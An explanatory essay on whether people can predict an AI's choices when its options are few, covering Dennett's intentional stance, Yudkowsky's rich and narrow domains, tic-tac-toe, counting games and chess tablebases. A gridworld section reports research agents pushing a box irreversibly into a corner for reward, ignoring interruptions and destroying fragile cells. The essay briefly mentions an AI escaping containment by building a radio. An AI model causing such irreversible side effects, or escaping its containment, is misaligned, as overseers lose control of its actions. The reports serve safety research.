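# Can people predict what an AI will do when it has few options?

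## What does it mean to predict an AI from its options?

Predicting an AI from its options means working out what it will do from what it can do and what it is trying to achieve, without reading its code or tracing its computations. People predict chess opponents and pets in much the same way. But according to Vinge's Principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart. Some writers on AI safety make an exception when the AI has very few options.

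The strongest defensible version of the exception is that a person who knows an agent's goal can work out what the agent will do in a small closed environment, even if that agent is far more intelligent in general.

### An agent, its options and its surroundings

A driverless taxi can help define the terms. A passenger gets in and asks to go home, across a river. The taxi can take a bridge (twelve minutes), a tunnel (fifteen) or a ring road (thirty). It has these times and shows them to the passenger on a screen.

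The taxi's software is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about. Its *option set* is the set of actions available to it at one moment of choice. At the last junction before the river, that set contains three roads. A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, including situations that never come up. If each of the three roads may be open or shut, and the taxi only takes an open one, there are 24 possible strategies for this junction alone.

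An *optimiser* is an agent that always picks an action with the highest expected value for its goal. Expected value is the average worth of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely each result is. If the goal is the shortest trip, an optimising taxi takes the bridge. In a *closed environment*, nothing outside the stated rules can affect, or be affected by, what the agent does. No real city is closed, since a water main may burst or the taxi company may have a deal with the tunnel's owner. The passenger who says "bridge" is assuming that only the goal and the three times on the screen determine the taxi's choice.

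The claim is that the passenger can predict where the taxi will turn at this junction, with this goal, even if its software knows every road on the continent and can plan a thousand routes in seconds.

In a bolder version of the claim, a short list of options is enough to predict what an AI will do, even without the goal and the closed environment. An engineer's version appears on Arbital, a wiki with many pages on AI safety. It describes one approach to building a safe Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which is to constrain its options so drastically that it has almost no room for strategy. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that its builders would also have to know that they had succeeded.

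### What a predictor might name

The passenger might predict the exact action, that the taxi will take the bridge. A more careful passenger might say it will take the bridge or the tunnel, but not the ring road. Another might give the bridge an 80 percent probability. Or the passenger might predict only the outcome, that the taxi will be outside the front door within 15 minutes.

These are easy to confuse, and success at one may be little evidence of success at the others. Chess provides a clearer example than taxis. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, as MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* recounts. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* supposes that Deep Blue has twenty legal moves. A spectator who gives each move a 5 percent chance says nothing useful about chess but is certain to be well calibrated. Being well calibrated here means that things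 given a 5 percent chance happen 5 percent of the time, which is guaranteed because Deep Blue will play exactly one of the twenty moves.

Arbital then describes a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the spectator would give for Deep Blue. The spectator expects the same moves from both players but quite different results at the end of the game. If Deep Blue plays a move the spectator thought unlikely, the spectator should conclude that it chose the move for a good reason, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue should be put down to an unlucky random pick. So a person can have probabilities for an agent's moves and still need to know what kind of agent it is to predict who will win.

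The claim about small closed environments is about predicting the exact action. The one built-in limit on this is a *tie*, where two or more actions have equal value to the agent, so its goal doesn't determine which one it takes. If the bridge and the tunnel both take twelve minutes, the passenger can use the goal to rule out the ring road, but not to predict which of the other two routes the agent will take.

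### The intentional stance

The passenger finds the best road and assumes that the taxi will take it. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. He explained it with the example of a person who wants to know the next move of the chess computer they are playing against.

Someone trying to predict a chess computer's move could follow its program line by line. Dennett called this the design stance, and it works as long as the machine does not break down. The person could instead take the physical stance and trace the electrical energy through the circuits to the response. Dennett thought this would work in principle but waste an enormous amount of labour in practice. He wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, let alone the physical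 stance. The remaining method is to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it.

"Rational" here means only that the predictor assumes the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal for its goal. The predictor then calculates from the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and its information, which can include more than the position of the pieces. In Dennett's example, a person's forecast may depend on whether the computer has the information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead and has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. If an agent has a model of the person predicting it, the prediction has to take that model into account.

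Dennett also gave an example with just two options. A mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Everybody knows the mouse will go to the cheese, even without having studied mice in mazes. They only need to assume that the mouse has noticed both, wants to eat and doesn't want to be eaten.

He called such predictions "very precarious" for several reasons. The predictor may be unable to find out the machine's goals or information, and even when known, these may not determine a single best move. The predictor may also be worse at chess than the computer. Finally, a flaw in the program may produce a move so bad that nobody reasoning about good moves would have thought of it. A strong player could dismiss the worry about being worse at chess in 1971, but after 1997 not even the world champion could.

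Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the steps of this procedure in *True Believers*. An observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and what it ought to want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. In many cases, though not all, this yields a single decision.

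He again used chess as his example. He wrote that an opponent's moves are unpredictable except when a move is "forced", meaning that one move is clearly best, typically as the least of the available evils. A typical position has very many legal moves, but only a few, "perhaps half a dozen", have anything in their favor. Even when the method cannot single out one move, "it can dramatically reduce the number of live options." In a position with twenty legal moves, narrowing them to six would improve the odds of a blind guess being right from one in twenty to about one in six.

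The same essay gives an example of how much a person can predict without knowing the details. A woman learns by telephone that her husband will be home in under an hour with his boss as a dinner guest, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. Someone who overhears her can expect a car to stop in the drive within the hour and two people to get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The eavesdropper doesn't know which junctions the car will pass or where it will brake. Dennett compared this with a Martian physicist who makes the same prediction by tracking every particle, and who would find the eavesdropper's success miraculous. He made the same point about stock traders. The method can predict with great confidence that a particular trader will not buy utilities today, even though it notoriously cannot predict exactly what the trader will buy and sell.

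When an AI has few options, a correct forecast supports the method of predicting from beliefs and desires only if the forecaster attributed the goal before seeing the choice. Otherwise, the forecaster could pick beliefs and desires to fit any choice. Dennett illustrated the problem with the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that this story adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to match.

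It does not much matter for prediction whether the taxi really wants to get anywhere. In 1971 Dennett treated the stance as a practical decision, neither right nor wrong, and said that it makes no difference to the calculation whether one talks of the computer's desires or its "goal-specifications". By 1981 he had gone further and held that anything this method reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) acknowledges a debate over whether AI systems have genuine beliefs, and argues that on Dennett's criterion the usefulness of treating them as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents.

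*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a mathematical account of treating a system as if it were an agent, using only its outward behaviour. On this account, there are generally many different ways to interpret the same system as an agent. This is a practical problem for prediction as well as a philosophical one, because two goals may both fit everything the taxi has done so far but imply different turns at the next junction.

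### Rich and narrow domains

A person can work out the best action, and not just guess at it, if the environment is small enough. The usual terms for this come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls a domain *rich*, relative to the intelligence of the people reasoning about it, to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, its space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for them to search for all the best ones. Second, what they know about how it works doesn't let them easily rule out that some event will happen, or that someone could reach some goal. A *narrow* domain is the opposite, one that people can search in full, such as tic-tac-toe. Since the definition is relative, the same game could be rich for a toddler and narrow for the toddler's parents.

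Yudkowsky's definition requires both conditions, but a definition on AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers explain AI risk, requires only one. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls a domain rich if people cannot find the best strategies, as in chess, or if they cannot put bounds on what is achievable, as in geopolitics. Chess is therefore rich by that definition, while by Yudkowsky's it depends on which kind of chess is meant.

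In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes real-world chess from logical chess. In real-world chess, a player can bribe the opponent, drug the opponent, or move the pieces while the opponent is looking elsewhere. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two disembodied players, and the rules of chess are the only laws of physics. Logical games are closed environments in the sense given above. He counts real-world chess as rich and logical chess as not rich. This fits his two conditions, because no human can search logical chess for the best strategies, but anyone can rule out some events in it, such as a bishop moving from a white square to a black one.

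Yudkowsky also lists some examples in order of increasing richness: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet, the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical go, even though go is a much larger game, because players with bodies and money can do more than mark nine squares. He thinks one generally has to imagine logical tic-tac-toe to get an indisputable example of a narrow domain, because everything in the physical universe interacts with everything else.

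Logical chess is not rich by Yudkowsky's definition, yet a good chess program will baffle most people who play it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible actions in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine every move it might make. It is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. People can therefore predict exact moves only in a narrow domain, and a domain can fall short of rich without being narrow.

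### "Extremely simple and sufficiently closed"

Arbital describes an exception to Vinge's Principle. People generally cannot predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than themselves, but this expectation "may break down if the domain is extremely simple and sufficiently closed." In such a domain, people may already know an optimal way to play, and then play beyond the human level is impossible.

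AISafety.info describes a "ceiling" on how good anyone can be at tic-tac-toe. A *performance ceiling* is the level of play that no agent, however intelligent, can exceed in a given environment. If people can reach it too, a superintelligent computer has no better strategy to find. Another page on the site, *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, gives the example of someone who has memorised the tree of all possible chess games and so can be certain of not losing to Magnus Carlsen. Memorising the whole tree is wildly infeasible for chess but feasible for tic-tac-toe.

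Yudkowsky's account of containability includes the same exception, with a condition. He writes that a domain people can search exhaustively may make even a superior intelligence containable, but only if the agent cannot do something like turn its transistors into a radio and get onto the Internet. If it can, its options always included actions in the real world, and the observers' list of them was incomplete.

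Both statements are hedged with "may" and give no number for "extremely simple" or "sufficiently closed". They also cover only one reason an agent might be hard to predict, which is that it is smarter than the people predicting it. Yudkowsky notes that an AI less competent than a human overall can still be unpredictable if it searches parts of a rich domain that humans handle badly. Even in a tiny game, people who are wrong about an agent's goal can predict the wrong move, however unintelligent the agent is.

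## Why can a person predict a perfect player of tic-tac-toe?

A person can predict a perfect tic-tac-toe player because the game is small enough to work out completely. The person can do this by *backward induction*, which means solving a sequence of choices by starting from the last one and working back. This gives every move a perfect player could make in each position. Some positions have only one such move, but others have several, and then the person cannot say which one the player will choose.

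### Working back from the end

In tic-tac-toe, X and O take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid. X goes first, and three in a row wins. A finished game can be scored +1 if X has won, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if O has won. When an unfinished game has one free square, only one move is possible, so the position has the same value as the finished game that follows. When there are two free squares, the value of each move is therefore known. X would pick the move with the higher value and O the one with the lower, and the value of that move becomes the value of the position. Repeating this step gives a value to every earlier position, back to the empty board.

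In symbols, let p be a position, A(p) the option set there, and p+a the position that follows action a. The value V(p) is:

- the result (+1, 0 or −1), if the game is over at p;
- the largest V(p+a) over all a in A(p), if X is to move;
- the smallest V(p+a) over all a in A(p), if O is to move.

The best actions are the ones that preserve this value:

B(p) = {a in A(p) : V(p+a) = V(p)}

If both players are optimisers and expect each other to play perfectly, every move they make will be in B(p).

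The method also applies to much bigger games. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. A perfect chess player therefore has a set of best moves too, but nobody can calculate it for the opening position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how chess programs such as Deep Blue instead look ahead as far as they can and then use an evaluation function to score how good each position seems. In tic-tac-toe the search reaches the end of the game, so neither the player nor the predictor has to estimate how good a position is.

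### A position with six free squares

Number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row. X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn.

| X | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | X |

O has six options but only two kinds of move, a corner or an edge. Flipping the board along either diagonal leaves the position unchanged, so the two free corners must have the same value, and so must the four edges.

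Suppose O takes corner 3. O now threatens to complete 3-5-7, so X has to take 7. X then holds three corners and needs one more mark to complete either 1-4-7 or 7-8-9. O has no winning move and can block only one of these lines, so X wins on the other. Both corners therefore have a value of +1, the worst result for O.

Suppose instead that O takes edge 2, threatening 2-5-8. X has to take 8, which threatens 7-8-9. O takes 7, which threatens 3-5-7, and X takes 3, which threatens 3-6-9. Only squares 4 and 6 are left, with O to move. If O took 4, X would take 6 and win, for a value of +1. If O takes 6, X fills the last square and the game is a draw, for a value of 0. O prefers the lower value, so it takes 6. Each earlier reply was the only one that avoided a loss, so edge 2 also has a value of 0.

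So the position is worth 0, and the best actions are 2, 4, 6 and 8. An optimiser will play an edge, but its goal doesn't determine which one, because all four lead to a draw. A perfect reasoner who knows nothing else about the agent has a one in four chance of naming the square, compared with one in six for a blind guess. Once O has taken an edge, however, the same reasoner can predict the remaining five moves.

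Few people play tic-tac-toe by backward induction. A program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972 made the first available move on a short list: win, block the opponent's win, make two threats at once, stop the opponent from making two threats at once, take the centre, take a corner, take an edge. A child can learn these rules and never lose. The rules aren't enough to predict another perfect player, because they pick one good move when there may be several. For instance, they pick the centre on an empty board, although all nine opening squares lead to a draw with best play.

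### Ties

In tic-tac-toe, several moves are often equally good, because a move can only lead to a win, a draw or a loss. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both players play perfectly, so someone predicting X's first move has one chance in nine of being right. If X opens in a corner, only one of O's eight possible replies, the centre, avoids a loss, so O's move is easy to predict. If X opens in the centre, O can safely take any of the four corners.

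Moves tie much less often when a program gives positions finely graded scores. Arbital's analysis of Deep Blue ignores exact ties on the grounds that they are unlikely when a program searches deeply. The rarity of ties does little to help a spectator predict the program's moves, because the spectator cannot calculate the scores.

Some moves are tied even though few people would think of them as equal. Suppose X holds 1 and 5, O holds 2 and 3, and X is to move. Taking 9 wins at once. Taking 4, 6 or 7 creates at least two threats, and O can block only one, so X wins on its next turn. If X's goal is only to win, all four moves are worth +1, and a perfect player might well pass up the immediate win. Most people would predict 9 because they assume, without noticing, that the player prefers to win quickly. A programmer could build in that preference by subtracting a small amount from the player's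 score for every move.

A penalty for each move doesn't break the tie between the four edges in the first example, since all four lead to games of the same length. To predict which edge the program will choose, a person needs to know how it breaks ties. A program that checks the squares in order and keeps the first best one will play 2, while one that keeps the last best one will play 8. Dennett called predicting from this kind of knowledge the design stance. If the program picks at random, nobody can have more than a one-in-four chance of predicting its move.

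### The performance ceiling

Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe can be empty, X or O, which gives 19,683 arrangements, but players can reach only 5,478 of them. That number falls to 765 if rotations and mirror images count as the same position. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), which applies similar reasoning to a related game with 25 tiles, explains that symmetry cuts the number of positions by a factor of about eight, with four from rotation and two from mirroring. The reduction is slightly smaller in tic-tac-toe because some positions are their own mirror images. A person could work through all 765 positions by hand, though it would be tedious.

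Perfect play by both sides from the empty board ends in a draw (a value of 0), so no player can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. In any position, a superhuman player and a competent child who both expect good replies choose from the same set of equally good moves, and differ at most in which of those moves they pick.

In tic-tac-toe, Vinge's Principle only means that a person who can predict a perfect player can also play perfectly, which many people can.

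The ceiling is less strict when the opponent makes mistakes. The value V(p) assumes that the opponent always makes a best reply, but an optimiser chooses its move based on what it expects the opponent to do. Suppose O picks its first reply at random and plays well afterwards. Seven of O's eight replies lose if X opens in a corner, but only four lose if X opens in the centre or on an edge. X would then have a reason to open in a corner, and the nine-way tie between openings would shrink to a four-way tie between the corners. An agent that was sure enough of a particular mistake might gamble on a move outside B(p). In games like these, a player with a better model of its opponent can win more often, and a predictor has to know what the player expects its opponent to do.

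### The same reasoning in a gridworld

Backward induction also works with one agent and no opponent. A gridworld is a small grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, introduced a set of gridworlds to test agents for unsafe behaviour. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It loses one point for each step and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

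They based one of these environments on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes. A box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, or take a longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. The designers wanted the agent to take the longer route, but the reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. They captured their preference in a separate score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts five points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and ten if it ends up in a corner.

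A person can predict a reward-maximising agent by working backwards from the goal. Being one step away is worth 49 points, two steps away 48, and so on. MASA's *Sokoban*, a later version of the puzzle, gives the coordinates needed to calculate the score for each route. The agent starts directly above the box, and the goal is two columns to the right and three rows down. If the agent pushes the box down, it can reach the goal in five moves and earn 45 points. If it pushes the box right, it first has to walk round to the box's left side, so the route takes seven moves and earns 43 points. The agent should therefore push the box down into the corner, which earns two more points but lowers its hidden score to 35. Ties remain here too, since the agent may be able to move right and down in a different order in the same number of moves.

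Leike and colleagues trained two agents, called A2C and Rainbow, by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase its reward. Both learned to collect a high reward but ignored whether they could move the box back. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) called DeepMind's results "unsurprising because the agents were not designed to solve these problems."

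The agents did what the reasoning implies, but this is a fairly weak test of prediction. The researchers published their account of the environment and the results together, so nobody had put a forecast on record beforehand. The agents also weren't smarter than the people studying them. The team needed a lot of tuning to get the agents to maximise the visible reward, and discarded the worst quarter of the 20 training runs. Someone asked to predict a randomly chosen run might have done worse than the published results suggest.

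Agents' behavior in the off-switch environment was harder to predict. The direct route crosses a square that half the time freezes the agent until the episode ends. The agent can switch this square off by first stepping on a button, but this route is longer. Episodes last up to 100 steps, so a frozen agent ends with −100 points. The direct route therefore earns less than −25 points on average, however short it is, while the route over the button earns more than zero if it takes fewer than 50 steps. Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent would use the button to get the highest reward. A2C did, but Rainbow took the direct route.

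The difference came from how Rainbow learned. When the square froze the agent, the software replaced its chosen move, left, with up, and Rainbow learned from the replacement. Its estimate of what happens after moving left was therefore based only on the times it got through. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had shown in 2016 that agents of this type would be indifferent to such interruptions. A person who knew only the grid, the four moves and the reward would have predicted A2C correctly and Rainbow wrongly, but a person who also knew how each agent learned could have got both right.

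In some later experiments, researchers changed the goal and kept the options the same. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes agents in a larger grid that could destroy neighbouring cells, with fragile green cells near the route to the goal. An agent trained only on the reward for reaching the goal destroyed green cells on the way. Another, trained with a penalty for side effects, started from the same position and left them intact. A person who knew what each agent could do, but not what it had learned to pursue, could not have predicted which one would destroy the cells.

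### What the predictor has to assume

The predictions about the tic-tac-toe edges and the box in the corner both depend on five assumptions:

1. The predictor knows all the agent's options. If the agent can do something that the rules leave out, the calculation is about the wrong problem.
2. The predictor knows the agent's goal. A parent playing O who wanted to let a child win would choose a corner in the worked position, because the corners lose.
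3. The predictor knows what each action leads to, including how any opponent will reply, and the agent expects the same. Rainbow's estimates left out the freezing, so it took a route that a correct calculation would have rejected.
4. The agent really does optimise. In another of DeepMind's gridworlds, A2C and Rainbow learned to cross a bridge between pools of lava. When the researchers moved the bridge by one square, both agents behaved erratically, sometimes walking straight into the lava or bumping into the same wall for a whole episode. They had the same four moves and the same goal as before, but a person who expected them to find the new safe route would have been wrong.
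5. The predictor knows how the agent breaks ties, if there are any. After watching a few games, a person might notice that a program always takes the lowest-numbered edge, but no amount of watching would help with a program that picks at random.

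## Does a short list of options make a choice easy to predict?

A short list of options does not by itself make a choice easy to predict. A tic-tac-toe player never has more than nine options, but the game also ends within nine moves, and either fact could explain why a person can work it out. We can separate these explanations by comparing games in which players always have few options but other properties vary. Two of those properties affect how easy a choice is to predict: length, which is how many moves ahead a player has to reason, and regularity, which is whether a simple rule gives the best move in every position.

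Most of the evidence comes from experiments on how well people play, and few of them tested prediction. But when a perfect player has exactly one best move, predicting what it will do requires finding that move. The share of people who find the best move is therefore a rough guide to the share who could predict a perfect player.

### The Game of 21

In the Game of 21, two players start from zero and take turns adding 1 or 2 to a running total. Whoever reaches 21 wins. A player has two options at every turn except at 20, where the only legal move is to add 1.

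Backward induction gives a complete strategy, which is to leave the total at a multiple of three. A player who leaves 18 will win, because the opponent has to make it 19 or 20, and the player can reach 21 from either. A player who leaves 15 can reach 18 in the same way, and so on down to 3. Whatever the opponent adds, the player can add enough to make the two moves total three.

An optimiser's move therefore depends only on the remainder after dividing the current total by three:

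- if the remainder is 1, it adds 2;
- if the remainder is 2, it adds 1;
- if the remainder is 0, it may do either, since both lose to a perfect opponent.

A player can face 21 different totals, from 0 to 20. The goal determines the move at 14 of them. At the other seven (0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18), the two moves are tied, meaning they serve the goal equally well. The game starts at 0, so if both players play perfectly, the first faces a tie on every turn and the second never does. Both players choose between the same two actions, but a spectator can predict all seven of the second player's moves and can only guess at the first player's without knowing how that player breaks ties.

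For *Epiphany in the Game of 21* (2010), Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler wanted a game that people could solve but most would get wrong at first. They compared it with a Game of 6, which has the same two options and the same rule but ends much sooner. A Game of 6 can play out in 13 ways, compared with 17,711 for a Game of 21.

*How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), a blog post on the experiment, reports that 42 of the 72 participants played five rounds of the long game and then five of the short one, while the other 30 played the short game first. The second player can always win, but made no mistakes in only 49 of 179 long games, or 27 percent. Among people who started with the long game, the second player made no mistakes in 2 of 20 games in the first round.

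Someone who chose at random until the last turn, and then took the win, would play a perfect game one time in 64. These people did so much more often, so they were not guessing. But a spectator who expected perfect play from the second player would still have got at least one move wrong in almost three-quarters of the games.

Playing the short game first helped second players, who then made no mistakes in 37 percent of their long games, compared with 21 percent for those who began with the long game. Most participants realised during five rounds of the short game, the Game of 6, that they might be able to solve it by calculation, and some could then apply the same idea to the long game.

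### How far away the end is

A related experiment shows the effect of length within a single game. In *Experience and insight in the Race game* (Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov, 2010), 72 people played in pairs, with 20 rounds per pair. A marker starts at position 1, the players take turns moving it forward by one, two or three places, and whoever reaches 15 wins. The winning strategy is to move the marker to 3, 7 or 11.

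At every position where a player could move to one of those three numbers, two of the three options were mistakes. The error rate nevertheless fell sharply towards the end of the game:

| Player's position | Best move | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | to 3 | 33% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | to 7 | 21% |
| 8, 9 or 10 | to 11 | 5% |

Gneezy and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They expected people to learn the game from the end back to the beginning. People would start by reasoning forwards, lose a few rounds from position 11, notice that they couldn't win from there, and then work out how to put the opponent there instead.

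The number of options still matters to some extent. SERC's *Introduction of Backward Induction Technique Using a Classroom Experiment* describes a lesson in which students play the Game of 21 several times, with fewer moves to choose from each time. They discover the winning strategy once the number of moves is small enough. But they have also had more practice by then, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having fewer moves.

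### A rule that people can see

Chess players are practised at thinking ahead, so they should do well in such games. For *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 of them, including 26 grandmasters, at two tournaments in the United States. Each pair played two versions of a race to 100, with $10 for the winner of each. On each turn, a player could add any number from 1 to 9 in one version and from 1 to 10 in the other.

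The two versions are almost identical mathematically. When players can add at most 9, the winning strategy is to leave the total at 10, 20, 30 and so on, and the second player can always win. When they can add at most 10, the totals to leave are 1, 12, 23, 34, 45, 56, 67, 78 and 89, and the first player can always win. In both versions, a player can find these totals by working backwards from 100, in steps of 10 in the first and 11 in the second.

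The chess players found the first version much easier. Levitt and colleagues counted a game as solved once one player had reached a winning number and made no mistakes afterwards. In the games with numbers up to 9, players solved 57 percent at the first winning number, 10. In the games with numbers up to 10, they solved only 13 percent at the first winning number and did not solve about two-thirds until 78 or later.

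One extra option can hardly explain such a large difference. Regular play is easier to predict only if the predictor notices the pattern. The researchers suggested that people easily notice when an opponent keeps landing on 60, 70 and 80, but may lose to one who keeps landing on 56, 67 and 78 without seeing any pattern.

Distance from the end had a large effect here too. In the version with numbers up to 10, players took their first chance to get onto a winning number only 10 percent of the time. When they had the chance to leave 89, the last winning number before 100, they took it 75 percent of the time. Games got this far without a solution only when both players had been making mistakes, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to better players.

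The same people also played the *centipede game*, which has two options and at most six turns. Players take turns to stop or continue while the total prize money grows. The first player can stop at once, taking $4 and leaving $1 for the opponent. If nobody ever stops, the first player gets $256 and the second $64, but the second player would get $128 by stopping on the last turn. Backward induction therefore predicts that the second player would stop on the last turn, the first player just before that, and so on back to the first turn.

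Only 4 percent of the first players stopped on the first turn. An inability to reason backwards cannot explain this, because fifteen people in the study had played both races to 100 perfectly, and none of those who moved first in the centipede game stopped on the first turn. Continuing was also profitable, because most opponents continued too. First players who continued on their first turn earned $44.85 on average. A forecaster could do the backward induction correctly and still predict the wrong action by misjudging what the players expected of each other.

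### Long games with and without a simple rule

A very long game can still be predictable if its rule is simple. Suppose two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total, and whoever reaches 3,000,000 wins. At 1,000,000, an optimiser will add 2, since that leaves a multiple of three. A person can work this out in a few seconds, even though the game may last another million moves or more.

A small irregularity can change this. Suppose the players of the Game of 21 may not land on 18. Someone who leaves 17 now wins, because the opponent has to jump to 19, and the player can then reach 21. Working back from 17, the other totals to leave are 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2, so the first player can force a win by starting with 2, whereas before the second player could always win. At a total of 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13, someone who had memorised the old rule would expect an optimiser to add 2, but it would now add 1.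 At 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15, they would expect adding 1 and adding 2 to be equally good, but an optimiser would now always add 2.

If the rules banned a hundred totals chosen at random in a race to 3,000,000, a person could not predict the players' moves with a single rule for the whole race. The person would have to work out how each ban changed the numbers below it. That would be tedious but feasible, because the running total is the only thing to track.

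Even a simple rule for predicting a choice may require knowing exactly how many players there are. In one puzzle, several lions stand in a line behind a sheep. The first lion may eat the sheep, but it will then fall asleep, and the next lion may eat that lion, and so on. Every lion would like to eat but would rather stay hungry than be eaten. A single lion eats the sheep. With two lions, the first leaves the sheep alone because the second would eat it. With three, the first can safely eat the sheep because the second would then have one lion behind it and would choose not to eat. The pattern continues, so the sheep is eaten exactly when the number of lions is odd.

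Each lion has two options and the rule is simple, but the right prediction depends on whether the number of lions is odd or even, so a person who miscounts a line of fifty lions by one will predict the wrong choice. *King of the Hill* (2016) describes laboratory experiments that test whether odd-even effects like this appear in people's behaviour.

### Chess with a few pieces

Chess endgames are much less regular. The number of possible moves usually falls as players capture pieces, and when only a few pieces are left, computers can solve the game by backward induction. They store the result of perfect play for every position in a *tablebase*. Someone who has the tablebase can look up the best moves without knowing any chess strategy.

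Building a chess tablebase takes a lot of computing. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes a set covering all positions with up to seven pieces, including the two kings. Generating the set took five months on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once and had more than a terabyte of memory.

Some of the forced wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. *Eight-piece tablebases* gives a record of 243 moves for six pieces and 517 for seven. Both figures count the moves needed to reach a simpler position that is still winning, usually by capturing a piece. Counted to checkmate, the seven-piece record is 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. All these figures are for play in which the losing side resists as long as possible and the tournament rules that would end the game as a draw don't apply.

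For a while the record for the longest win seemed to double with each extra piece, so people forecast about a thousand moves for eight pieces. But by 2022 the longest eight-piece win that the researcher Marc Bourzutschky had found was 584 moves. A participant in the forum discussion *8-piece endgame tablebases* (2022) pointed out that the existing tables covered only a small subset of eight-piece positions, so the true record was unknown.

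Much shorter endgames can also be too hard for an expert. With a king and queen against a king and rook, the player with the rook never has more than 22 legal moves. The player with the queen can nearly always win, and needs at most 31 moves to take the rook or give checkmate.

In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a grandmaster who won the US championship six times, tried to win this endgame against a computer. The machine defended with a table of perfect play built by Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs. Browne had 50 moves, the usual limit before a player can claim a draw without a capture or pawn move. He failed at the first attempt, studied the endgame, and tried again from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

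Every move in a lost position loses, so the computer playing Browne needed a goal beyond the result to choose among them. It picked the moves that delayed the loss longest. This left fewer moves tied, which made its choices far easier to predict for someone with the table, but it did not help a person who could not calculate how long each defence would last.

Such difficulties still occur in tournaments. ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (3)* describes a 228-move game that ended only when an automatic 75-move rule applied. A tablebase later showed that one side could have forced checkmate from the final position in 39 moves.

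### Measuring how difficult a choice is

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) used tablebases to study human mistakes on a much larger scale. They took about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and about a million games between top players, and kept the positions with six pieces or fewer. They called a move a *blunder* if it made the result under perfect play worse, for example by turning a win into a draw. They excluded positions where no blunder was possible, including all lost positions. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

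They measured the difficulty of a position P by its *blunder potential*:

β(P) = b(P) / n(P)

Here n(P) is the number of legal moves and b(P) is how many of them are blunders, so the blunder potential is the chance that a player who picked a move at random would blunder. In the tic-tac-toe position where O has six free squares and loses by taking either of the two free corners, it is 2/6, or about 33 percent. When O replies to a corner opening, seven of its eight moves lose, so the blunder potential is about 88 percent.

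This separates the number of options from the danger they present. A choice between two moves, one of them a blunder, has the same blunder potential as a choice between 20 moves, ten of them blunders. Anderson and colleagues found that the actual rate of mistakes roughly followed a simple formula:

chance of a blunder ≈ β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The number c is how many times more likely the player is to choose any particular safe move than any particular blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of about 6 percent for amateurs and 1 percent for top players, whether there are two moves or twenty. When nine in ten moves are blunders, the rates rise to about 38 percent for amateurs and 8 percent for top players.

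In positions with only one safe move, players still made more mistakes as the number of legal moves grew, because each extra move was another blunder to avoid.

The researchers then tested how well a computer could predict whether a player had blundered. They built a set of 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They tried predicting from the difficulty of the position, the ratings of the two players, and the time left on the player's clock:

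| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

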